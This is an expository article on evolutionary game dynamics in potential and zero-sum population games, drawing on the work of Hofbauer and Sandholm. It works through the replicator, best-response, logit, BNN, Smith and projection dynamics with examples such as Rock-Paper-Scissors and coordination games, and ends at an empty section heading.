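# Evolutionary dynamics of potential and zero-sum games in the work of Hofbauer and Sandholm

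## Population games and the dynamics studied in them

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour changes in a large population whose members repeatedly play the same game and adjust their strategies by simple rules. In the original biological models, a behaviour spreads because animals whose behaviour suits their surroundings leave more offspring. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe the field as population dynamics applied to game theory. Biologists introduced it, they write, though classical game theorists had anticipated parts of it. Economists later used the same equations for people who imitate one another or look for a better reply.

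Josef Hofbauer, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, and William Sandholm, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, did much to work out which games have orderly dynamics and why. Hofbauer came to the question from the differential equations of ecology and genetics, and Sandholm from economic models of large groups, such as drivers on a road network. Their work centres on two kinds of game. In a potential game, a single function of the population's behaviour determines every agent's gain from switching strategy. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add to zero. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) placed zero-sum games and a large family of potential games inside one wider class.

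### Strategies, payoffs and population states

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player that depends on everyone's choices. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the payoff matrix A has the rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). Rows give a player's own choice and columns the opponent's, in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

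A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-Paper-Scissors has only one, in which both players choose each strategy with probability 1/3. The traditional argument for expecting equilibrium play assumes that players know the game and correctly anticipate what the others will do. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, finds the last assumption the hardest to accept, especially when there are many players. John Nash had sketched another interpretation in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in which large populations of participants know little about the game but learn from experience how well each strategy does.

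A population game replaces individual players with a continuum of agents of total mass one. The population state x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the shares of agents using each of the n strategies, so its entries are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the simplex, which for three strategies is a triangle with one pure strategy at each corner. The payoff vector F(x) lists what each strategy earns at state x. If agents are paired at random to play a symmetric two-player game with matrix A, strategy i earns Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ on average, or F(x) = Ax. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if r, p and s are the shares of the three strategies, the payoffs are F(x) = (s − p, r − s, p − r). Payoffs need not be linear in the state; the delay on a congested road, for example, typically rises faster than the number of cars.

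A state x is a Nash equilibrium of a population game if every strategy in use earns the highest payoff available. Equivalently, the dot product (y − x)'F(x) is at most 0 for every state y, which means that no other mixture of strategies would earn more than x does against a population at x. Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium.

The equilibria of a game can depend on whether agents meet members of their own population or of another. In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk earns −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. With a single population, the only equilibrium is half Hawks and half Doves. If members of one population meet only members of another, there is also an equilibrium in which the first population is all Hawks and the second is all Doves. A Hawk there earns 2 and would earn 1 as a Dove, and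 a Dove earns 0 and would earn −1 as a Hawk.

In general, the state is a pair (x¹, x²), a point in a product of two simplices. If U¹ and U² are the payoff matrices of the two player positions, both with rows for the first player's strategies, the payoffs are F¹ = U¹x² to the first population and F² = (U²)'x¹ to the second. Agents do not interact within their own population, so a strategy's payoff does not depend on how many of them use it, which has strong consequences for zero-sum games.

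### From individual switching to an equation of motion

A revision protocol gives, for each pair of strategies i and j, the rate ρᵢⱼ at which an agent playing i switches to j. This rate may depend on current payoffs and on the population state. Agents revise only occasionally, and they respond to present conditions without forecasting. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls these assumptions inertia and myopia and notes that each supports the other, since a strategy that does well now will probably keep doing well if everyone else adjusts slowly.

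The equation for the whole population follows by counting. Suppose there are N agents, each with a random alarm clock that rings at an average rate R. When the clock of an agent playing i rings, the agent switches to j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R. In a short time dt, the agents playing i receive about N·xᵢ·R·dt opportunities, and about N·xᵢ·ρᵢⱼ·dt of these lead to a switch to j. The rate R cancels. Dividing by N and adding over all strategies gives

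ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where ẋᵢ is the rate of change of strategy i's share. The first sum is the inflow from other strategies, the second the outflow to them. With several populations, each one has its own equation of this form, and the payoffs link them.

For a finite population the equation is only an approximation, because who revises and when is random. Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that if the switch rates vary smoothly enough with the state, then for large N the random process stays, with probability close to one, as near as one likes to the solution of the equation up to any chosen date T. The theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon. If all switch rates are positive, a finite population keeps returning to every possible state, whatever the solution of the equation does.

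### Six dynamics

Six protocols recur in Hofbauer's and Sandholm's work. Several use the excess payoff F̂ᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x) − x'F(x), which is strategy i's payoff minus the population's average payoff. [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The *replicator dynamic* models imitation. A revising agent looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and copies that agent's strategy only if it earns more, at a rate proportional to the difference, so ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. Inflow minus outflow is then xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊). The bracket equals Fᵢ − Fⱼ, and the equation reduces to

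ẋᵢ = xᵢF̂ᵢ(x).

Under the replicator dynamic, the percentage growth rate of the share of the population using a strategy equals the strategy's excess payoff, which is its payoff minus the population average. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection, with payoffs as rates of reproduction.

Under the *best response dynamic*, revising agents always switch to a strategy that is optimal at the current state:

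ẋ ∈ B(x) − x,

where B(x) is the set of best responses, mixtures included. The membership sign is there because ties leave several directions open. While one strategy is the only best response, the state heads straight for that corner of the simplex and slows down as it gets closer.

The *logit dynamic* smooths this rule by letting agents make mistakes, costly ones less often than cheap ones:

ẋᵢ = exp(Fᵢ(x)/η) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ(x)/η) − xᵢ.

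The noise level η determines the size of the errors. When η is large, choices are almost uniformly random, and as η falls towards zero, the rule approaches exact best response.

Agents who compare strategies with the population average follow the *Brown-von Neumann-Nash (BNN) dynamic*. They switch to better-than-average strategies at rates proportional to the excess payoffs:

ẋᵢ = [F̂ᵢ(x)]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [F̂ⱼ(x)]₊.

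George Brown and John von Neumann devised the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games, and a year later Nash used a discrete-time version to prove that equilibria exist. Sandholm points out that the dynamic has a weakness as a model of behaviour, because agents must know the average payoff, which they could not easily find out unless a planner announced it.

The *Smith dynamic*, which Michael Smith proposed in 1984 for drivers choosing routes, asks for less information. An agent picks an alternative from the list of all strategies, compares its payoff with that of the current strategy, and switches at a rate proportional to the gain, ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊:

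ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x)]₊.

The Smith protocol differs from the replicator protocol only in how an agent finds an alternative strategy. An imitator has to meet someone who already uses it, while a Smith agent can try a strategy that nobody uses.

Finally, the *projection dynamic* moves the state in the feasible direction closest to the payoff vector. Inside the simplex this means subtracting the plain mean of the n payoffs from each of them, without weighting strategies by their popularity:

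ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x) − (1/n) Σₖ Fₖ(x).

One behavioural interpretation of the projection dynamic is that agents abandon rare strategies at high rates out of insecurity, since the rate of switching away from strategy i is inversely proportional to xᵢ, the share of agents using it. The dynamic is mathematically convenient, but Sandholm doubts that it suits applications because it is discontinuous at the boundary of the simplex.

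An example from Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how the rules differ. Suppose 60 per cent of agents play Rock, 30 per cent Paper and 10 per cent Scissors, so x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The payoffs are 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for Rock, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for Paper and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 for Scissors. The average payoff is 0.6(−0.2) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.1(−0.3) = 0, as always in a symmetric zero-sum game, so excess payoffs equal payoffs.

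The replicator rule multiplies each strategy's share by its excess payoff and gives (−0.12, 0.15, −0.03). Paper is the best response, so the best response rule gives (0, 1, 0) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). Only Paper has a positive excess payoff, 0.5, so under the BNN rule Paper changes by 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, Rock by −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 and Scissors by −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. The table adds the other three dynamics, with η = 0.5 for logit. Its last column shows the inner product of the direction of motion V(x) and the payoff vector.

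| Dynamic | Rock | Paper | Scissors | V(x)'F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Best response | −0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| BNN | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Smith | −0.41 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Logit (η = 0.5) | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Projection | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.38 |

Paper grows under every rule, but the share of its growth that comes from Rock varies: four fifths under the replicator rule, six sevenths under best response and only two fifths under projection. Under the logit rule, Scissors also grows even though it is the worst strategy, because it has so few users that more agents switch to it by mistake than leave it.

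BNN moves in the same direction as best response here, at half the speed, because only one strategy does better than average. The directions differ when a second strategy does too. At x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the payoffs are (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). Best response gives (0.5, −0.1, −0.4), so Paper loses users, while BNN gives (0.10, 0.06, −0.16), and Paper gains them.

### Positive correlation, rest points and stability

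The rules differ in detail, so general theorems need a property that many of them share. The most useful is positive correlation, which requires that V(x)'F(x) > 0 whenever the state moves. This means that the direction of motion makes an acute angle with the payoff vector, or equivalently that growth rates and payoffs have positive covariance across strategies, with each strategy weighted equally. The condition is weak because it rules out only half of all directions and lets a strategy with a middling payoff grow or shrink. All the entries in the table's last column are positive, though logit satisfies the condition only approximately. When everyone already plays the best strategy, logit errors move some agents to worse ones, which makes the product negative.

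Positive correlation guarantees that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the dynamic. At an equilibrium x, any feasible motion V is a non-negative multiple of y − x for some state y, so V'F(x) ≤ 0 by the definition of equilibrium. Positive correlation then implies V = 0. Nash stationarity is the stronger requirement that the rest points be exactly the Nash equilibria. The best response, BNN, Smith and projection dynamics satisfy it. Noise slightly displaces the rest points of the logit dynamic from the equilibria.

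The replicator dynamic fails Nash stationarity because imitators cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. If everyone plays Rock, Paper would earn 1 against the average of 0, yet its share stays at zero forever. Rock-Paper-Scissors therefore has four rest points under the replicator dynamic, the three corners and the centre, of which only the centre is an equilibrium. More generally, the dynamic rests wherever all strategies in use earn the same, even if an unused one would earn more. No solution that starts with all strategies in use converges to a rest point that is not an equilibrium, although the state can stay near one for a long time. Sandholm attributes the failure to agents relying only on imitation. If they also make Smith-type comparisons, however rarely, the dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity.

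Explicit solutions to a dynamic's equation are almost never available, so the standard way to show where the dynamic ends up is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that never increases (or never decreases) along any solution. It is strict if it changes whenever the state moves. In the one-population Hawk-Dove game, let h be the share of Hawks. Hawk's payoff minus Dove's is 1 − 2h, so the replicator dynamic is ḣ = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The squared distance from equilibrium, L = (h − ½)², changes at the rate 2(h − ½)ḣ = −4h(1 − h)(h − ½)², which is negative except at the rest points 0, ½ and 1. Any population that starts with both Hawks and Doves therefore approaches half of each.

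Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, proves in general that if a strict Lyapunov function L exists on the whole simplex, a solution can keep returning arbitrarily close to a state only if that state is a rest point. This rules out cycles and chaos. If z is not a rest point, then along the solution starting at z, L is below L(z) after one unit of time. By continuity, L also falls below L(z) along any other solution that passes close enough to z. Since L never increases along a solution, that solution cannot then return arbitrarily close to z.

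A state is Lyapunov stable if solutions that start close enough to it remain close. It is attracting if solutions that start nearby converge to it, however far they stray on the way. Asymptotic stability requires both properties, and global asymptotic stability also requires convergence from every starting point. Sandholm gives an example of a state that is attracting but not Lyapunov stable, the only rest point of a flow that runs clockwise around a circle. Every solution converges to this point, but one that starts just past it first travels almost all the way round. In Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamic, the centre is Lyapunov stable but not attracting, because solutions that start near it follow closed orbits around it and do not converge to it. In the Hawk-Dove game, the mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic but not globally so, because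 a population made up entirely of Hawks stays that way.

### The textbooks

The standard treatments prove overlapping results but use different terms. Hofbauer and Sigmund wrote *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (1998), the successor to their 1988 book, as mathematicians interested in biology. They begin with the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators, prey and competing species, turn to games in the second of four parts, and finish with population genetics. This order is natural because Hofbauer showed in 1981 that a change of variables turns the replicator equation into a Lotka-Volterra equation.

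They use the term "partnership games" for games in which both players always receive the same payoff, and they link these games to gradients, the directions of steepest ascent of a function. Average payoff in partnership games rises along solutions of the replicator equation, just as average fitness rises under natural selection in the simplest genetic models. A chapter on two populations compares partnership games with zero-sum games, in which a certain quantity stays constant along solutions.

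Weibull (1995) wrote *Evolutionary Game Theory* for economists with a year of graduate study. He starts from equilibrium concepts and examines which of them an evolutionary process supports. He treats partnership games as doubly symmetric games, in which the payoff matrix A equals its transpose. His central result for these games is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under the replicator dynamic, average payoff rises at a rate equal to twice the variance of payoffs in the population. Weibull also includes Viktor Losert and Ethan Akin's result that each solution converges to a single rest point.

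He also shows that convergence extends beyond games with common interests. Adding a constant to a column of A changes everyone's payoff by the same amount, so incentives and the replicator dynamic stay the same. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 3 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. As defection spreads, average payoff falls from 4 to just under 3 before recovering to 3. Adding suitable constants to the columns makes the game doubly symmetric, and average payoff then rises throughout. He gives zero-sum games no section of their own and uses Rock-Paper-Scissors as an example of a game with constant total payoff.

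Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, which circulated as a draft in 2009 and appeared in 2010, starts from revision protocols and allows any number of populations and non-linear payoffs. Sandholm organizes the chapter on global convergence by class of game: potential games, stable games, supermodular games (in which higher choices by some agents make higher choices more attractive to others) and games that players can solve by discarding dominated strategies. Common-interest games are an example of potential games. Zero-sum games are null stable, Sandholm's term for the borderline case of stable games. He returns to them in the chapter on non-convergence, where he derives the constants of motion that explain their cycles.

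Sandholm's 2015 handbook chapter condenses this material for a single population and renames stable games "contractive games". He states its theorems for whole families of dynamics. In a potential game, for instance, every sufficiently smooth dynamic with positive correlation approaches only rest points, whichever protocol generates it. For contractive games, he has to treat each family separately.

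## Potential games and why payoff-following dynamics converge in them

In a potential game, changes in a single function, the potential, reflect every agent's gain from switching strategy, so the potential rises whenever agents tend to move towards strategies with higher payoffs. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the class in 1996 for games with finitely many players, but special cases had appeared earlier. Fisher's 1930 theory of natural selection contains one, and the economist Martin Beckmann and two colleagues used another in 1956 to analyse road traffic.

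### Finitely many players

Monderer and Shapley call a game a potential game if there is a function V of the players' strategies such that, whenever one player switches strategy and the others do not, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as V. Equivalently, each player's payoff is V plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. V is unique up to an added constant.

In Weibull's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Switching to defection therefore gains a player 1 if the other cooperates and 3 if the other defects. These gains equal the increases in a potential function V that is 0 at mutual cooperation, 1 when exactly one player defects and 4 at mutual defection. V is highest at mutual defection, where both players earn less than they would if both cooperated.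 A potential measures incentives to switch strategies, so it can increase even when everyone ends up with lower payoffs.

A combination of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no single player can raise the potential V by switching. If players switch one at a time, each to a strategy with a higher payoff, V rises at every step. Since the number of combinations is finite, the process has to stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

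Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, restates a test due to Monderer and Shapley that shows whether a game has a potential without searching for V. In a two-player game, two strategies for each player give four combinations, which form a square with one player switching strategy along each side. The game has a potential if and only if, around every such square, the payoff changes of the players who switch sum to zero.

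The Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test. Starting from mutual cooperation, player 1 defects (+1), player 2 defects (+3), player 1 goes back to cooperating (−3) and player 2 does the same (−1), for a total of 0. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Starting from two heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, player 2 returns to heads and player 1 does the same. Each move gains the player who makes it 2, for a total of 8. Matching Pennies therefore fails the test, because a potential function would have to rise by 2 at each of the four moves and still return to its initial value.

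Squares are enough because one can build the potential from them. Write U¹ and U² for the players' payoffs and set V to zero at some starting combination (1, 1). To reach (i, j), let player 1 switch first and player 2 second, and add up their gains:

V(i, j) = [U¹(i, 1) − U¹(1, 1)] + [U²(i, j) − U²(i, 1)].

By construction, V changes by player 2's gain whenever player 2 switches strategies. For a switch by player 1 from i to k while player 2 plays j, the switching players' gains around the square with corners (i, 1), (k, 1), (k, j) and (i, j) sum to zero, which rearranges to V(k, j) − V(i, j) = U¹(k, j) − U¹(i, j), as required.

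### Populations

Sandholm (1997) extended the idea to population games in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, which appeared in print in 2001. A population game F is a potential game if some function f of the state has the payoffs as its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ for every strategy i. When a few agents move from i to j, f changes at the rate Fⱼ − Fᵢ, which is what each of them gains.

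If payoffs are differentiable, such an f exists exactly when

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for all i and j.

Sandholm calls this condition externality symmetry. Extra users of strategy j must affect the payoff to i just as much as extra users of i affect the payoff to j. With random matching, F(x) = Ax and the derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ is the entry Aᵢⱼ, so the condition is that A equals its transpose. Two matched agents then always receive the same payoff, and the potential is f(x) = ½x'Ax, half the average payoff.

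Sandholm also derived this definition as the limit of Monderer and Shapley's. Suppose N identical players choose from the same strategies, and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each one. In a potential game, one can write the payoff to a player using strategy i as the amount by which the potential would fall if that player left. As N grows, a single departure changes the state less, and this payoff approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ.

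The 2001 definition uses partial derivatives, which describe what happens when newcomers arrive. It therefore requires payoffs for populations larger or smaller than the actual one, and often there is no obvious choice. For example, the matrix A with rows (4, 0) and (3, 2) is not symmetric, so F(x) = Ax fails the test. But strategy 1's payoff minus strategy 2's is 4x₁ − (3x₁ + 2x₂) = x₁ − 2x₂, the same as in the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so agents who compare payoffs face the same incentives in both games.

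Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, therefore proposed a definition that uses payoffs only at actual population states. It subtracts the unweighted mean from every payoff, as the projection dynamic does inside the simplex, to give ΦF(x). This preserves all payoff differences. F is a potential game if ΦF is the gradient of a function f on the simplex, which means that moving agents from i to j changes f at the rate Fⱼ − Fᵢ. For the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 2), f = ½(x₁² + 2x₂²) is such a function.

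The two definitions cover the same games as long as population sizes are fixed, because some extension of the payoffs always satisfies the older definition, even if the natural one does not. In the example, the function (13x₁² − 7x₂² − 6x₁x₂ + 6x₁ + 30x₂)/8 has partial derivatives that equal 4x₁ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1. The older definition is still the one to use if agents can leave the game for an outside option with a fixed payoff, since they then care about the level of payoffs as well as the differences between them. For random matching, the new definition also agrees with Monderer and Shapley's, in that the population game has a potential if and only if the game that the matched agents play has one.

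For a single population there is a test with three strategies at a time, equivalent to a condition that Hofbauer gave in 1985. With a matching matrix A, it requires

Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼₖ + Aₖᵢ = Aᵢₖ + Aₖⱼ + Aⱼᵢ

for every triple of strategies. The matrix with rows (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3) passes, since 1 + 4 + 1 = 2 + 2 + 2. Rock-Paper-Scissors fails: the left side is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and the right side is 3. If a matrix passes, one can make it symmetric by choosing a reference strategy k and subtracting Aₖⱼ − Aⱼₖ from every entry in column j. With k = 3, the first matrix becomes (4, 3, 2), (3, 5, 4), (2, 4, 3), and half the quadratic form of that matrix is the potential. Games with two strategies always pass, because two members of any triple coincide. The Hawk-Dove game, for instance, has the potential h − h², where h is the share of Hawks.

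*Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) gives a definition that also covers infinite strategy sets. As the population moves along a straight line from one state to another, the potential must change at a rate equal to the payoff difference between the two mixtures. Milchtaich considers Sandholm's 2001 definition narrower, arguing that it admits a symmetric two-strategy game only if both players always earn the same. That is true if one extends the payoffs by the same matrix formula, but not in general, as the extension just given for (4, 0) and (3, 2) shows.

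### Genes and roads

Matching with common payoffs looks like a special case, yet it is the basic model of natural selection at a single gene. Suppose the gene has n variants with frequencies x₁, …, xₙ, and an organism that carries variants i and j has fitness wᵢⱼ. The order does not matter, so W is symmetric. Fisher's selection equation is

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Wx)ᵢ − x'Wx],

which is the replicator dynamic for the game with matrix W. The two variants have common interests because they inhabit the same body. If organisms with two different variants have fitness 2 and those with two copies of one variant have fitness 1, average fitness is 1 + 2x₁x₂. It rises until both variants are equally common, when it reaches 1.5.

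In a congestion game, payoffs need not be linear. Drivers choose among routes, each route is a set of roads, and the delay c(u) on a road depends on the mass u of drivers who use it. A driver's payoff is minus the sum of the delays along the route. One more driver on route i slows the drivers on route j only on the roads that the two routes share, and the effect in the other direction comes from the same roads, so externality symmetry holds. The potential is

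f(x) = −Σ ∫₀ᵘ c(z)dz,

where the sum runs over all roads and u is each road's current traffic. The integral adds up the delays that drivers would have met had they entered the road one after another, which generally differs from the total delay u·c(u) that they actually suffer.

If delays increase with traffic, f is concave. Sandholm concludes in his 2001 paper that the equilibrium is unique, but strictly, only the traffic on each road is unique. For example, if every journey passes through two successive pairs of parallel streets, many different allocations of drivers to the four routes put half the traffic on each street. Milchtaich avoids this problem by defining the state as the traffic on each road.

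### Why the potential rises

A state x is a Nash equilibrium if (y − x)'F(x) is not positive for any state y. In a potential game, this expression is the rate at which f changes as the state starts to move from x towards y, so the equilibria are the states from which f does not increase to first order in any feasible direction. Every local maximum of f is therefore an equilibrium, which proves without a fixed-point theorem that an equilibrium exists. Some minima and saddle points are equilibria too. If f is concave, the only equilibria are its global maxima, and the game is also a stable game.

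An even split between two strategies can be an equilibrium with a continuum of agents but not with a finite number. Suppose agents earn 1 if they choose the same strategy as their match and 0 otherwise, and exactly half the population uses each strategy. In a finite population, an agent who switches puts the new strategy in the majority and gains by it. With a continuum, one agent's switch does not change the shares, so the even split is an equilibrium, although it minimizes the potential.

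Now let the state follow any dynamic ẋ = V(x) with positive correlation. By the chain rule,

d/dt f(x) = ∇f(x)'ẋ = F(x)'V(x) > 0 whenever V(x) ≠ 0.

Under the 2009 definition, the gradient of the potential is ΦF, which is F with the same number subtracted from every payoff. The entries of V add up to zero, so the subtraction does not change the product F'V. The inequality F'V > 0 also holds in Rock-Paper-Scissors under most of the same dynamics, but that game has no potential function that could increase, so the inequality does not prevent cycles.

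The potential is thus a strict Lyapunov function for every such dynamic. If the dynamic is also smooth enough to have unique solutions, each solution approaches a connected set of rest points on which f is constant, so neither cycles nor chaos can occur. If the dynamic also satisfies Nash stationarity, which Sandholm called noncomplacency in the 2001 paper, all these rest points are Nash equilibria. The replicator dynamic lacks this property, so the theorem guarantees only that its solutions approach rest points. Sandholm's 2015 handbook chapter extends the argument to the best response dynamic and, with a modified potential, to the logit dynamic.

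The theorem guarantees convergence to a set of equilibria, which is a single state if the equilibria are isolated. Otherwise a solution may in principle drift along a continuum of equilibria for ever. Such continua are common in some applications. In *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, Bervoets and Faure (2018) study people in a network who contribute to a local public good until their own and their neighbours' contributions add up to 1. If the network is just two linked people, any division of the total is an equilibrium. Using a sufficient condition for a continuum of equilibria, they found one in at least 4 of the 6 connected networks of four people, and in at least 99.5 per cent of those with ten.

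No single state on a ridge can be asymptotically stable, since there are other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, so we ask whether the whole ridge attracts nearby states. In the 2001 paper, Sandholm proved that, under positive correlation and Nash stationarity, an isolated set of local maxima of f attracts nearby states, and that the converse holds if a smooth enough path joins every two points of the set. Bervoets and Faure similarly showed that, under the best response dynamic in their networks, a connected set of equilibria is an attractor if and only if each of its members is a local maximum of the potential.

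They also found that the result depends on gradual adjustment. It still holds in discrete time if people move in turn or in small enough steps, but may fail if everyone switches at once. For example, if two players who want to match each other start on different strategies, and both switch to the other's current choice in every round, they never match, even though the game has a potential.

### The replicator dynamic as steepest ascent

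For the replicator dynamic, one can say exactly how fast the potential rises. Writing F̄ for the average payoff,

d/dt f(x) = Σᵢ Fᵢxᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) = Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)².

The second step uses the fact that Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) = 0. The right side is the variance of payoffs across the population. The identity holds in any potential game, whether or not payoffs are linear. Under common interests, f is half the average payoff, so the average payoff grows at twice the variance, which is Fisher's theorem.

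Among all the dynamics that climb the potential, the replicator dynamic takes the steepest path, provided one measures distance in a particular way. The direction of steepest ascent is the one that gains the most height per unit of distance travelled, so it depends on the definition of distance. With ordinary distance it is ΦF(x), the direction of the projection dynamic. Siavash Shahshahani introduced a different measure in 1979 for population genetics. At a state x where every strategy is in use, a small displacement z has squared length

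Σᵢ zᵢ²/xᵢ.

A given change in a strategy's share therefore counts for more when the strategy is rare. It contributes about seven times as much length at a share of 1 per cent as at 50 per cent.

The gradient of f under this measure is the displacement V, with entries adding to zero, that satisfies Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ/xᵢ = Σᵢ Fᵢzᵢ for every feasible z. This holds for all z only if Vᵢ/xᵢ and Fᵢ differ by the same constant c for every strategy, so Vᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − c). Because the entries of V add to zero, c is the average payoff F̄, and V is the replicator dynamic. Its squared length is Σᵢ xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)², which is again the variance of payoffs.

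Replacing each share xᵢ by yᵢ = 2√xᵢ shows the same thing geometrically. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 4, so the flat simplex becomes a piece of a sphere of radius 2, and Shahshahani's length becomes ordinary length on the sphere. Replicator solutions follow the steepest path up the potential on this sphere. Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, uses a non-Euclidean distance in examples including the evolution of the sex ratio and chemical kinetics.

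This property depends on the game having a potential. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the replicator dynamic follows closed orbits, so it cannot be steadily climbing any function, however distance is measured.

### Two basins and the worse equilibrium

The coordination game with payoffs 1 and 2 on the diagonal shows what climbing the potential does and does not achieve. Agents who both choose strategy 1 earn 1 each, those who both choose strategy 2 earn 2 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. If x is the share playing strategy 1, the payoffs are x and 2(1 − x), and the potential is

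f(x) = ½[x² + 2(1 − x)²].

The potential's slope, 3x − 2, equals the payoff difference between the strategies. The potential is therefore lowest at x = 2/3, where both strategies earn 2/3, and rises to 1/2 at x = 1 and to 1 at x = 0. All three states are Nash equilibria, but only x = 0 and x = 1 are stable.

With two strategies the state can move only left or right, so positive correlation fixes its direction. Every dynamic with that property and Nash stationarity leads the whole population to strategy 1 if more than 2/3 play it at the start, and to strategy 2 if fewer than 2/3 do. A third of the starting states therefore lead to the equilibrium where everyone earns 1 instead of 2. Once there, the population can leave only if more than a third of its members switch together.

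The table covers this game and the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 2), which has the same payoff differences and therefore the same potential.

| Share playing strategy 1 | Gain from choosing 1 over 2 | Potential | Average payoff, rows (1, 0), (0, 2) | Average payoff, rows (4, 0), (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | −1.10 | 0.535 | 1.07 | 1.97 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.340 | 0.68 | 2.48 |
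| 2/3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.335 | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

In the second game, the better equilibrium, where everyone plays strategy 1 and earns 4, has the lower potential. If 60 per cent of the population starts on strategy 1, the potential rises from 0.340 to 1 while the average payoff falls from 2.48 to 2.

The problem persists in the very long run, when random errors can carry a finite population from one basin to another. Lawrence Blume showed that when agents matched in a potential game choose by a logit-type rule and errors become rare, the population spends almost all its time at the global maximum of the potential. In the second game, this maximum is the equilibrium with payoff 2.

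Frequent errors can also leave only one peak. The logit dynamic climbs the function f(x) − η Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, where η is the noise level and the second term is larger when strategies are more evenly spread. In both coordination games, the second derivative of this function with respect to x is 3 − η/(x(1 − x)). If η is at least 0.75, this derivative is never positive, so the function has only one peak. At η = 0.75 the peak is at about x = 0.09, and the population ends up there even if everyone starts with strategy 1.

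With three strategies, the potential no longer determines which equilibrium the population reaches, because two dynamics that both increase it can lead from the same starting point to different local maxima. Adding a third strategy that pays 3 when matched with itself, and starting with shares of 64.5, 31.5 and 4 per cent, gives payoffs of 0.645, 0.63 and 0.12. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of strategy 1's share to each of the others keeps growing, and everyone ends up on strategy 1. The projection dynamic first moves the users of strategy 3 to the other two in almost equal numbers. By the time strategy 3 has disappeared, about 66.5 per cent play strategy 1, just short of the two thirds above which it pays more than strategy 2, so everyone ends up on strategy 2.

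Milchtaich interprets the increase in potential in a way that does not depend on the dynamic. If agents switch a few at a time, the increase equals the total gain they make from their own switches, whatever order they move in. In the 1–2 game, these gains total 0.165 as x goes from 0.7 to 1. The average payoff rises by twice as much, 0.33, because the switches also affect everyone else. Agents already playing strategy 1 gain 0.255 and those still playing strategy 2 lose 0.09, a net gain of 0.165.

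### When climbing the potential is efficient

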